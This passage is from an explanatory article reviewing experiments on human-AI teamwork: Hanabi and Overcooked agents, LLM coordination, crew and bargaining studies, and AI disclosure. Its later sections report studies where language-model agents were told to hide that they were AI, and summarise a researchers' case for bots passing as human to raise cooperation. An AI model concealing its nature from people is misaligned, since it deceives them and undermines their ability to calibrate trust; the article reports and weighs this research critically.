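That estimate goes well beyond the data. When playing with other AIs, the seven serious agents threw away playable cards on between 0% and 0.5% of their turns, so an increase of one percentage point is twice the entire range. Within that range, the fitted line predicts a difference of at most about 4.5 points. RandomBot made the mistake on 4.1% of its turns, so by this estimate its rating would fall by 37 points on a 35-point scale. Including RandomBot cuts the estimate from 9 points per percentage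 point to 2.5.

The individual agents don't fit the line closely either. SmartBot discarded playable cards about four times as often as Other-Play (0.4% versus 0.1%), yet people rated the two agents about equally.

Playing a card that is certain to fail should annoy people at least as much, since it costs the team a life. But even the sign of the correlation depends on which agents are included. With all eight agents it is 0.33, which would mean that people like this mistake. Removing RandomBot lowers it to 0.06, and also removing HolmesBot, a rule-based agent that tends to lose early, lowers it to −0.16. Both agents rarely made the mistake because their games ended before they had learned much about their cards.

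The study has more direct evidence that people notice blunders. Participants could press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent could have known that the card would fail. Such plays made up only about 1% of turns in the games between AIs, so they seem heavily overrepresented among the complaints.

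When people pressed the button after a discard, however, the agent could have known that the card was playable in only 13% of cases. Ignored hints may explain some of the rest. If someone points out a card's colour to mean "play this" and the agent discards it, the person sees a blunder. But the agent may have known only the colour, which does not show that the card was playable. The move then looks wrong because the partners have different conventions, so an agent that never makes a literal mistake could still cause the same frustration.

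### Off-belief learning

The follow-up also included three agents trained by off-belief learning, which earned some of the highest teamwork ratings. People therefore don't seem to object to learned agents as such. These agents also scored better with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did, so in this case high ratings accompanied better scores.

Off-belief learning aims to stop private conventions from forming. In self-play, an agent learns to read hidden meanings into its partner's past moves while the partner learns to put them there. An off-belief agent interprets past moves as if the players had chosen them at random, but when planning, it assumes its partner will play sensibly from now on.

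Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy game. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5 points. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point.

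Agents trained by self-play use the light as a signal, but some learn that "on" means cat and others that it means dog. They earn 10 points when paired with copies of themselves. With unfamiliar partners, they earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 the other half, for an average of zero.

Off-belief learning leads to a different choice:

1. Bob treats Alice's signal as random, so the light tells him nothing. A guess would be worth 0 on average, and he takes the 0.5 instead.
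2. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet whatever her reasons were. He guesses correctly and the team earns 10 − 5 = 5.
3. Alice compares 0.5 for the light, 1 for ending the game and 5 for removing the barrier. She removes the barrier.

Agents that train separately all reach this solution, so they earn 5 points with strangers as well as with copies of themselves. They give up the 10 points that a shared code would bring, but they never lose 10. Alice removes the barrier only because she expects Bob to act sensibly. If she expected his future moves to be random too, removing it would waste money and she would end the game.

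Hanabi has too many possible situations to work through this way. Instead, a neural network learns which hands a player could be holding if all the earlier moves had been random. On each turn, the training program draws one of these hands, simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply, and uses the result to update its estimate of how good the move was. This produces a level-1 agent, which uses only the literal content of hints.

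A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, so it can infer that its partner probably had a useful reason for pointing out a card. Each higher level builds on the one below it in the same way. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has only one solution, given the level below it and a fixed training setting. Separately trained agents should therefore arrive at the same conventions, apart from errors in training.

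Their average scores in Hanabi were:

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents of its type | With an imitation of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

In self-play, SAD, Other-Play and level 4 score almost the same, and level 1 scores the lowest of the five. But when paired with a program trained to imitate people's online games, level 1 scores five points more than Other-Play. The program is only a rough substitute for a human partner. Scores with it also look worse than those from the board game club, partly because Hu and colleagues now gave a team zero when it lost all its lives. In the club, teams that lost all their lives kept their points, which happened in 45% of the games with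 Other-Play.

### What people and off-belief agents have in common

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares the conventions of experienced players with those of off-belief agents up to level 5. Both often play a card immediately after their partner points out its colour. Based only on the hint's literal information, a level-5 agent should fail 41% of the time when it does this, but it fails only 0.8% of the time. People beat the literal odds by almost exactly the same margin. Off-belief agents learned this convention without seeing any human games, and it may be one reason people find them good partners, though nobody has tested this directly.

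Experienced players also use a convention called the finesse, in which a player gives a hint about one card to get a partner to play another. Fukushima and Puphal looked at cases where people played a card they had received no hints about, right after a colour hint about another card. Based only on the literal content of the hints, the chance of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Off-belief agents almost never make such plays. Most participants in the 2025 study were probably too inexperienced to notice the absence of the finesse, but an expert might find an off-belief agent frustratingly literal.

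People can also invent a convention halfway through a game if they see that their partner will understand it. Off-belief learning does not capture this, because the agent keeps interpreting past moves as if they came from the policy it started from, whatever its partner actually does.

### Language models and the hidden pet

Language models can have such problems too, even though they are trained on a great deal of writing about how people communicate. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had several models play the game with the cat and the dog, and told them to aim for a high score with independently developed partners. Different models playing together still averaged well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the barrier.

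In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better than the other, but then chose "light on" for cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2 decided that "light on" naturally meant dog.

More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models found the safe solution that several larger ones missed, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 became more willing to gamble when it was told that its partner was a copy of itself. Its rate of removing the barrier fell from about 75% to about 5%, even though copies of the model did not reliably agree on a code.

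A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions solved the problem in this game, and the models consistently removed the barrier. In other games, the same instruction made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option even when they had time to develop a convention with their partner during play. The models also could not talk before the game, whereas a language model working with a person can usually ask what a signal means.

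## A cooking game in which the agent acted too fast

Hanabi players take turns, so a fast agent waits for its partner. In Overcooked, both players act at the same time, and an agent may take many actions while a person takes one. In an experiment on the effect of this speed difference, teams of a person and a fast agent scored 13% as much as two copies of the agent. When the researchers slowed the same agent to human speed, the mixed teams reached 75% of the better benchmark, but that benchmark had also fallen.

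### Cooking with a copy and with a person

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) turned the cooking game Overcooked into a research task in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. On each step, each cook can move one square, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them. One kitchen layout is so cramped that the cooks easily collide. In another, neither cook can serve a soup alone.

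The researchers trained one agent by self-play and another with a program that imitated recorded human games. They tested both with a stand-in for a person, a second imitation program built from different games. The self-play agent did very well with a copy of itself but far worse with the stand-in. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the stand-in was a weaker player. To find out how much, the researchers trained a third agent with the stand-in. When paired with the stand-in, this agent scored well above the self-play agent, so much of the loss came from poor coordination.

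A study with 60 people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agent trained on human data outscored the self-play agent (p = 0.01), but that result excludes 41 games, including many in which participants watched or obstructed the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Real people may have narrowed the gap by learning the agent's habits, which the stand-in could not do. In the cramped kitchen, for example, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter, even if someone was in the way, so people learned to stand somewhere else.

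### Why the agent blocks or waits

Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why it works less well for cooperation. In the competitive example, the agent picks a move that earns 3 points against a perfect opponent and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, the agent picks a move that earns 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but if the partner makes a mistake, the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

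In the kitchen, a self-play agent acts as though its partner will do what a copy of itself would do. In a layout with two pots, it used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent waited for them to empty the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, its play usually depended on both cooks going round in one particular direction, and it kept colliding with people who went the other way until they gave in. These habits closely resemble the private conventions that agents develop in Hanabi.

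The difference in speed between the program and a person adds to the problem. Carroll and colleagues also tested a program that calculates the best plan for both cooks and recalculates it after every step. It did worse with the stand-in, and much of the drop seemed to occur because it planned for a partner who moves optimally, while people play much more slowly. If the plan has the person out of a narrow passage in two steps and they take ten, the program's cook arrives early and gets stuck behind them.

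### The same agent at two speeds

In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) changed how fast an agent acted while keeping its policy the same. They trained the agent by self-play. In one study it acted on every frame of the game, its native speed. In the other it paused between actions, for lengths of time drawn from human players' pauses.

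Participants played 20 rounds and earned 20 cents for each soup their team delivered. The researchers compared the mixed teams with pairs of agents and with 62 human pairs, who were the baseline for both studies.

| | Native speed | Human speed |
|---|---|---|
| People who played with the agent | 91 | 85 |
| Complementarity ratio | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| AI pairs compared with human pairs | AI pairs better | No detectable difference |
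| Mixed teams compared with both | Worse | Worse |
| Division of work | The person did more of everything | The agent leaned towards onions, the person towards plating and serving |

Surprisingly, people did more of every task when the agent was fast, even though an agent that acts many times a second should have been able to do most of the cooking. One explanation is that the agent spent much of its time stuck. When the agent runs at native speed, a person stays still for many of its steps in a row, which a copy of the agent would rarely do. Roessling and colleagues point out that the policy had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did, so a slower partner was unfamiliar. They did not report how often the agent waited or collided, data that would have tested this explanation.

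### How much slowing the agent helped

Part of the nearly sixfold rise from 0.13 to 0.75 comes from a weaker benchmark. The benchmark was a pair of agents, which worked very fast at native speed. Slowing the agent also slowed those pairs, so the ratio would have risen even if the mixed teams had delivered the same number of soups as before.

Let H be the average score of the human pairs and A that of the AI pairs at native speed. The mixed teams scored 0.13A at native speed. At human speed they scored about 0.75H, because the AI pairs were then level with the human pairs. Slowing the agent therefore raised the mixed teams' output only if

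0.13A < 0.75H, or A < 5.8H

If the fast AI pairs scored three times as much as the human pairs, the mixed teams' score rose from 39% to 75% of the human pairs' score, almost doubling. If the fast AI pairs scored six times as much, the mixed teams' score fell slightly, from 78% to 75% of the human pairs' score.

Soup counts would settle this, but Roessling and colleagues report only ratios and statistical tests. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), which describes the software behind the experiment, gives the nearest count. In a smaller study, a self-play agent paired with a copy of itself delivered about 7.5 soups a round. The game ran with a "frame-skip of five", which normally means that the agent chooses an action only every fifth frame. An agent that acts on every frame could make up to five times as many moves, though the soup would take just as long to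 cook. A could therefore plausibly be several times as large as H.

The statistical tests weakly suggest that slowing the agent helped. Mixed teams did worse than the same human pairs in both studies, but the evidence for a gap was much stronger at native speed (p < 0.001) than at human speed (p = 0.04), with similar numbers of participants. Even so, Roessling and colleagues write that matching the agent's speed to people's "did not improve aggregate team performance". They base their case for better coordination on the clearer division of roles and on a measure of how evenly the partners shared the work, which rose from 1.27 to 1.39. This is evidence about how the teams worked more than about how well they performed, because a team can divide its work clearly and still deliver less soup.

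At human speed, the AI pairs and the human pairs scored about the same, so by this measure the agent was as competent as a person. But a person and an agent together scored about 25% less than either kind of pair. Similarly, in the Pong-like game, human pairs outplayed mixed pairs even though the bots were about as skilled as people.

Some of the 25% may come from the choice of participants. Roessling and colleagues excluded 45% of the people they recruited for the human pairs, compared with 10% and 22% for the mixed teams. One inattentive player can spoil the data for a whole pair, so the human pairs that remained may have been unusually attentive.

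The agent's pauses may also have been a problem. They were as long as a person's but had nothing to do with what was happening in the kitchen. A person who stops in front of a pot may be waiting to see what their partner will do. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that people use timing as a signal and expect their partners to do so too. This agent's random pauses would have misled anyone who read meaning into them.

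Slowing an agent down also sacrifices speed unnecessarily if the problem is that it never trained with a slow partner. Roessling and colleagues suggest training agents at a range of speeds. If that worked, an agent could stay fast without getting in people's way.

### Training with many kinds of partner

Fictitious co-play was an early attempt to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners without human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent with all of these versions as partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

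The separately trained partners had different habits, such as which way to step around someone, and the earlier versions stood in for less skilled people. With a simulated person, the new agent's team delivered 10.6 soups a round, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained without the earlier versions. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

In an online study with 114 people, agents trained with fictitious co-play outscored those trained with self-play and two other methods. The people rarely moved, which is unusual in self-play but common among half-trained partners. This fits the idea that self-play agents have trouble with partners who stand still, although the experiment varied the partners' skill, not their speed.

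However, an agent can only learn to handle the kinds of partner it meets in training. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where onion soup is more efficient to make. Partners trained by self-play all make onion soup, so the new agent never meets anyone who prefers tomatoes, and it spoils the soup when a person starts making one with tomatoes.

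*Beyond Partner Diversity* therefore adds a reward for steering the team towards patterns of play that work well. The researchers first train a pool of varied teams, rewarding agents for actions that make a useful response from a teammate more likely. A second program learns to estimate which of these teams the current game most resembles. The quality of the current play is then

Q = Σ p(m) × S(m)

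where p(m) is the estimated probability that the play comes from team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the pool has a good team with a score of 0.9 and a poor one with 0.4. If the current play looks 20% like the good team and 80% like the poor one, Q is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. If a few steps later it looks 60% like the good team, Q rises to 0.70 and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the 0.20 increase.

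Thirty people tested the method. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent. The largest gain came in a kitchen where one person and the agent had to pass ingredients along a chain. Teams scored 251 points with the steering agent, compared with 217 and 174 with two agents trained mainly for partner diversity. Across the kitchens and team sizes, the steering agent was significantly better in four of 12 comparisons. The game waited until every player had chosen an action, so the agent could not act too fast.

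Another approach is to vary the kitchen as well as the partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a stream of computer-generated kitchens with six partners, each at several stages of its own training. The agent also learned to predict how the kitchen would look one step later, which is hard without anticipating the partner's next move.

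In games with 73 people in two kitchens, this agent scored higher than five other agents, including one trained by fictitious co-play. It had never seen either kitchen, though four of the others had trained in them. In tests with other AIs, it also adjusted to its partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot, where the partner was likely to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that the team would finish at least one soup.

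These results show that training can make an agent a better partner than other agents are, but comparisons with human partners are harder to find. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen and did slightly better with an agent trained on deliberately different conventions (p = 0.045). The result is borderline and comes from one kitchen, but it suggests that mixed teams don't have to be worse than all-human teams.

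### How people rated these agents

Participants preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all the alternatives, in line with its scores. But ratings and scores did not always match. Strouse and colleagues found no significant difference in deliveries between an agent trained with a model that imitated human players and one trained in a group of agents that learned together, yet participants clearly preferred the first.

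Zhang and colleagues found that people rated their agent as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than the other five. An agent can also earn good ratings by being predictable. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), a study with 130 participants, one agent always went anticlockwise around the kitchen. People could easily adapt to it, which improved its ratings. Klein and colleagues described this trade-off between adaptability and predictability. In a narrow kitchen, people may like either quality because it prevents collisions.

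In the teams of two people and an agent in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, participants generally rated the steering agent favourably compared with the other agents. Despite the higher scores, they still trusted their human teammate more.

### Language models in a real-time kitchen

Language models can have the opposite problem and answer too slowly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, built a burger-making agent on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. The model was too slow to choose every move, so fixed rules controlled the agent from moment to moment. The model revised the agent's plans every 25 time steps in a 500-step game.

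The researchers tested whether it helps if the agent models its partner. In one version of the agent, the language model reviewed the person's actions and messages every 75 steps and wrote a short description of their habits, such as a preference for urgent orders. The agent then used this description to plan. Each of the 68 participants played three games with this version and three with a version that lacked it. The researchers also divided participants into four groups that differed in who could send messages. The average of each person's best score was:

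| Who could send messages | Agent without partner model | Agent with partner model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
| Only the person | 176 | 169 |
| Only the agent | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

Modelling the partner made no significant difference to the scores. In an earlier test with a simple rule-based partner, the average score was 136 with modelling and 115.5 without it, but each version played only ten games, and the scores varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

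Teams scored highest when neither partner could send messages and lowest when both could. To send a message, participants had to click buttons with the mouse while steering their cook with the keyboard, and many said that messaging added to their workload. Most who could send messages averaged less than one a game. Participants also found the agent's messages hard to follow while cooking and paid more attention to what it did.

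People sent so few messages that two-way communication was close to letting only the agent write. The five-point difference between those two groups is therefore hard to attribute to people's messages. Each group had only 16 to 18 members, so the difference may partly reflect who was in each group. Spoken messages would leave people's hands free and might work better.

The ratings were more favourable to partner modelling than the scores. Participants felt that the agent with a partner model understood them better, although they did not know which version had one. They also reported understanding it slightly better. Many judged understanding by whether the agent complemented their actions and avoided repeating their work. The share of the work done by the agent was about two percentage points higher with the partner model.

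More recent models are better at coordinating their timing with others. According to *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, some frontier models now match people on a cooperative task in which timing is the only way to communicate. Agents that operate a computer through its screen still seem to have trouble balancing speed and accuracy, and they tend to wait longer to be right. In a shared kitchen, a person waiting for such an agent might not know whether it is thinking or has stopped.

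## A flight-control task in which people believed a crew member was an AI

The cooking agents were machines, so people had to cope with both the agents' behavior and the knowledge that they were working with an AI. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) seems to separate these two factors. Crews flying a simulated spacecraft did worse when one member was "Alice", a person whom the researchers introduced as a state-of-the-art AI.

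The experiment does not separate the effect of the belief from the effect of behaviour, because crews with Alice also differed from the all-human crews in several other ways.

### The task and the person behind Alice

In the Apollo Distributed Control Task, three crew members steer one spacecraft back to Earth through a series of rings. One moves it left and right, another moves it up and down, and the third sets its speed. Each crew member has a different view, and random turbulence keeps pushing the craft off course. Five of the 15 rings are easy, with 2.5 times the spacecraft's radius, five are intermediate, with twice its radius, and five are hard, with 1.5 times its radius. The flight ends early if the spacecraft hits or misses a ring.

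Crews came in for three sessions at least a day apart. The communication rules changed every five flights. Depending on the rule, crews had to stay silent, could use only command words such as "left" and "faster", or could talk freely.

In crews with Alice, an experimenter who knew the task well always set the speed. This is a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine. Qin and Sajda, in *Teaming with AI*, a short companion paper, also state that a human expert controlled the agent. The two kinds of crew compare as follows:

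| | All-human crews | Crews with Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the speed | A novice | An experienced experimenter |
| Equipment for setting the speed | VR headset and hand controller | Monitor and keyboard |
| Speed pilot's voice | Natural | Electronically altered |
| What the others believed | All three were human | One was an AI |
| When they took part | First phase | Second phase, with new participants |
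| Crews analysed | 10 | 12 |
| Crews excluded | 13 of 23 | 1 of 13 |

The experimenter's skill should have helped. In a drone-flying experiment reported in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), teams averaged 398 points with an expert human pilot and 249 with a novice. But that expert deliberately prompted teammates for information at the right moments, while Alice's operator had trained to behave consistently and so may have adapted less to each crew than a novice would.

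The analysis excluded eight all-human crews because of technical problems and five because someone did not complete all three sessions. Excluding the crews that did not finish may have biased the sample toward unusually motivated ones.

### Worse flying, less talk and more button presses

All-human crews passed more rings (p = 0.0001). Qin and colleagues give the averages only in a graph, but their test statistic implies a gap of about two standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The difference was detectable on the intermediate (p = 0.03) and hard rings (p = 0.05), but not on the easy ones (p = 0.44).

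These figures don't fit together well. A crew's total is the sum of its easy, intermediate and hard rings, yet the gap in the total is far clearer than the gap at any single level. If the scoring was the same throughout, crews that did well at one level must have tended to do worse at another. That seems unlikely, because a crew had to pass the easy rings to reach the hard ones.

Participants flying with Alice also pressed their controls much more often around each ring (p < 0.0001), while Alice pressed about as often as a human in the same seat. Crews with Alice spoke less often (p = 0.048) and for less time (p = 0.015).

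Participants' pupils were wider when they flew with Alice, which usually indicates greater arousal. They also blinked more (p = 0.04), which Qin and colleagues interpret as either lower engagement or higher mental load, two quite different explanations. The two participants' brain signals were more synchronized in one of four frequency bands (p = 0.03), with no significant difference in the other three.

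Trust in Alice rose significantly across the sessions. After the first session, participants rated Alice as less helpful than all-human crews rated their speed pilot, but this difference had almost disappeared by the third. The performance gap between the two groups was not statistically significant in the first session (p = 0.11) but was in the third (p = 0.001), so people can come to trust a partner more even while their team performs worse than all-human crews.

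### Did the belief cause the bad flying?

Qin and colleagues propose, roughly, that working with an AI made people tense and less engaged, so they talked less and tried to compensate by steering more, which upset the crew's coordination. The two kinds of crew differed at each step, but the experiment doesn't show that one step caused the next, because the researchers did not vary arousal or steering separately and did not report a test of the whole chain.

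The experimenters varied the communication rules, and the results count against silence as the main cause. Crews with Alice did worse both when nobody in either group could speak (p = 0.002) and when everyone could talk freely (p = 0.001). Changing the rules made no significant difference to either group's performance.

Some of the drop in talking also came from Alice. The decline in how often people spoke was statistically significant only for the speed pilot, who was the experimenter. But participants steering left and right did talk for significantly less time.

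Bad flying could explain the extra steering, since a craft that is off course needs more corrections. Alice may also have flown at speeds that novices found difficult. The researchers could not tell this from the number of button presses, because they counted a long press and a short tap equally.

### A cleaner test with a drone crew

In an earlier study, Cooke and colleagues varied what people believed about the pilot without changing the pilot's skill or equipment. Teams of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets, communicating only by text. The pilot was always an ordinary participant, but the researchers told half of the 20 teams that the pilot was a computer program and the other half that it was a person at another site.

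Teams that believed the pilot was a program scored 256 points, almost the same as the 259 scored by teams that believed it was a person (p = 0.94). The two groups also sent similar numbers of messages. With ten teams in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but probably not one as large as in the Apollo task.

People who thought the pilot was a program rated it more highly as a team member and were more eager to work with it again. They also made more suggestions (696 versus 511 across all missions), although the overall difference was not statistically significant. Cooke and colleagues interpret the extra suggestions as a sign of a need for more control, which would fit the extra steering in the Apollo task.

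Of the participants who were told the pilot was an AI, 90% later said they had suspected it was a human. The question may have revealed that the pilot was human, because it asked whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was a human participant. If they did have doubts during the task, the experiment was a weak test of how believing the pilot was an AI affected the team.

*Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* reports that people who believed a teammate was artificial performed worse overall but better on the hardest task. The Apollo crews, by contrast, fell behind on the harder rings. In the Pong-like game, telling people that their partner was an algorithm made no difference to performance. The Apollo result therefore looks more like the combined effect of belief and everything else about Alice than a typical effect of belief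 alone.

### What the label costs in bargaining

The evidence that the label matters is stronger when people divide money. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) analysed 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three. Each player saw the other two labelled as "Human" or "AI" but did not know their own label. All the players were human, and the researchers assigned the labels regardless of how people played.

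In each of ten rounds, the group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third, or all three could agree. Each point started at about 25 pence and steadily lost value, so delay cost everyone money. In groups with both labels, the average results per round were:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
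| Payoff when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Payoff overall, counting exclusion as zero | £0.879 | £0.725 |

Players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Exclusion from deals accounted for only 29% of the gap, and worse terms within deals for the other 71%. Players labelled as human who faced one opponent of each kind already favoured the "human" in their first offers, with 3.3 points against 2.4 for the "AI". The payoff gap showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds. Only 9% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were real, so this experiment is a much more convincing test of belief than the drone experiment.

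But the label seems to have changed who got the money more than how much the group earned. The mixed groups had about equal numbers of players with each label, so their average payoff was about £0.80, almost the same as the £0.805 in groups where everyone had the human label. A team could similarly become less fair without doing its task any worse. The game is also partly competitive, whereas the members of a spacecraft crew all want to get through the same ring.

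Godazgar and colleagues also told some groups that the AI players were acting on behalf of people. The gap was £0.148 in these groups and £0.160 when the AI supposedly acted for itself, with no detectable difference between the two. Someone who sends an AI to negotiate for them may therefore get a worse deal, even if the AI bargains as well as they would.

The penalty may depend on whether people can single out the AI. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that labelling a group member as AI had no detectable effect on cooperation when people received only anonymous, group-level feedback. In the bargaining game, by contrast, every offer specified how much each labelled player would get.

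### AI members that nobody had announced

An AI can still affect a team when its teammates aren't told it is an AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied 905 people in 572 groups of three. Some groups were all human, while others included one or two language-model agents. The researchers did not tell participants that any teammate might be an AI and instructed the agents never to reveal that they were.

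Participants did a task alone, discussed it by text for ten minutes, and then did it again alone. They ranked items for surviving in the cold, considered a dilemma about a self-driving car, or invented a film plot. A supportive agent encouraged people and looked for agreement, while a contrarian one questioned and challenged them.

People correctly identified AI teammates only 30.8% of the time. They mistook human teammates for AI almost as often, in 27.6% of cases, so calling someone an AI was barely better than a guess. The agents still had large effects. Compared with all-human groups, groups of two people and one agent differed as follows, in standard deviations:

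| | Supportive agent | Contrarian agent |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | No significant difference | −0.67 |
| Quality of discussion | +0.59 | −0.86 |

Psychological safety is the sense that one can speak up or take a risk without being punished. The effects on psychological safety and discussion quality remained after Yan and colleagues controlled for how well participants had identified their teammates. This is good evidence that an agent's manner can change a team even when people don't know it is an AI.

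In the survival task, people who had talked with a contrarian agent improved their individual rankings more than people in all-human groups did, by roughly 0.85 standard deviations. Being challenged apparently helped them find better answers, even though it made the discussion less comfortable. There was no such benefit in the other two tasks.

Yan and colleagues did not compare the AI with an argumentative human, who might have had the same effects. They also conclude that "disclosure alone is insufficient" to deal with an agent's influence. This is plausible, but unlike the student groups in the next section, none of their groups knew about the AI, so they could not measure the effect of disclosure.

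### Whether to tell teammates

If people cooperate less with a partner because it is an AI, a developer has a reason to hide that it is one. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this most clearly. The researchers had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Each participant's partner was a human or a bot, and the researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and the others the opposite. This design separates the effect of what participants believed about their partner from the effect of how the partner behaved, which the Apollo experiment could not do.

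People cooperated more with bots that passed as human than with real humans. Labelling the bots as bots reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to eliminate this advantage. The researchers told another 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot as a human, but this did not help.

An adaptive agent can make the problem worse by becoming less cooperative when people don't cooperate with it. The bot in this experiment lowered its expectations when its partner defected, which made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Its expectations fell further when people knew it was a bot.

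Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues make a case for hiding the label by comparing it to orchestra auditions held behind a screen so that prejudice doesn't affect the choice. People might similarly accept not being told who is a machine in return for better cooperation. The researchers acknowledge that hiding a machine's identity is ethically harder to justify than blind hiring, and that the people affected would have to agree to it. But an agent can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it isn't one, so people would have to accept a general policy in advance instead of consenting each time.

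On the other side, the technology ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that people should have a right to know by default, at least where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He added that dealing with another person has hard-to-measure benefits that developers can easily overlook when pursuing efficiency. Yan and colleagues raise the related concern that people cannot question or resist an influence they don't recognise.

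Deception also makes trust difficult to calibrate. Someone who thinks an AI teammate is human will expect human strengths and weaknesses, and may rely on it for the wrong things. The harm could be greater if they later learn the truth. Yan and colleagues told participants about the deception at the end and received no complaints, but people have less reason to feel betrayed by a stranger in a ten-minute chat than by a colleague of several months.

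The conflict between honesty and performance may not arise in every team. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a literature review, concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. Disclosure can even help, since Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot than to a person. Godazgar and colleagues point to studies in which the penalty for being labelled an AI was smaller when agents acted fairly or the group shared cooperative norms. It seems better to try these approaches first, since they don't require deceiving anyone.

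## Student groups with a talkative AI member

In the Mario kitchen, an AI that joined one pair also disrupted the pair next to it. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spillover in conversation, in small student groups at the University of California, Irvine. The AI talked more than anyone else in its groups. Students who worked with it responded less to their teammates and reported a weaker sense of belonging than students in all-human groups.

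### The mountain rescue

Each group had to decide whether to send a rescue team to a climber trapped near a summit as a storm approached, and to justify the decision to the authority that would approve it. Midway through, the researchers revealed that the climber had ignored weather warnings and had not registered a route, so the groups also had to consider what rescuers owe to someone who has been reckless.

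SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), a detailed account of the study, gives most of the figures. Sixteen groups had two students and an AI, and 17 had three students. Each group typed in a shared chat for about 18 minutes. Eighty students took part, though 33 full groups would need 83.

The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and appeared in the chat as "Clever Lamarr". The researchers instructed it to act like a fellow student and avoid the usual language of a helpful chatbot. The consultant Scott Graffius (2026) adds in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that they limited its messages to 50 tokens, roughly 35 to 40 words.

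### How to score a conversation

The researchers analysed the chats with Group Communication Analysis, a method that Dowell, Nixon and Graesser (2018) introduced. It measures how similar each message is in meaning to earlier ones.

A program learns from a large collection of text which words tend to occur in the same documents. It then turns each message into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that messages about similar things get similar vectors. The similarity of two messages is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the messages are identical and about 0 if they have no meaning in common.

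Suppose Ana sends the first and fifth messages in a chat, and Ben sends the second and seventh. The program compares Ben's first message with the one Ana sent one place earlier, and his second with the one she sent two places earlier. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.10, Ben's responsivity to Ana over these two gaps is

(0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20

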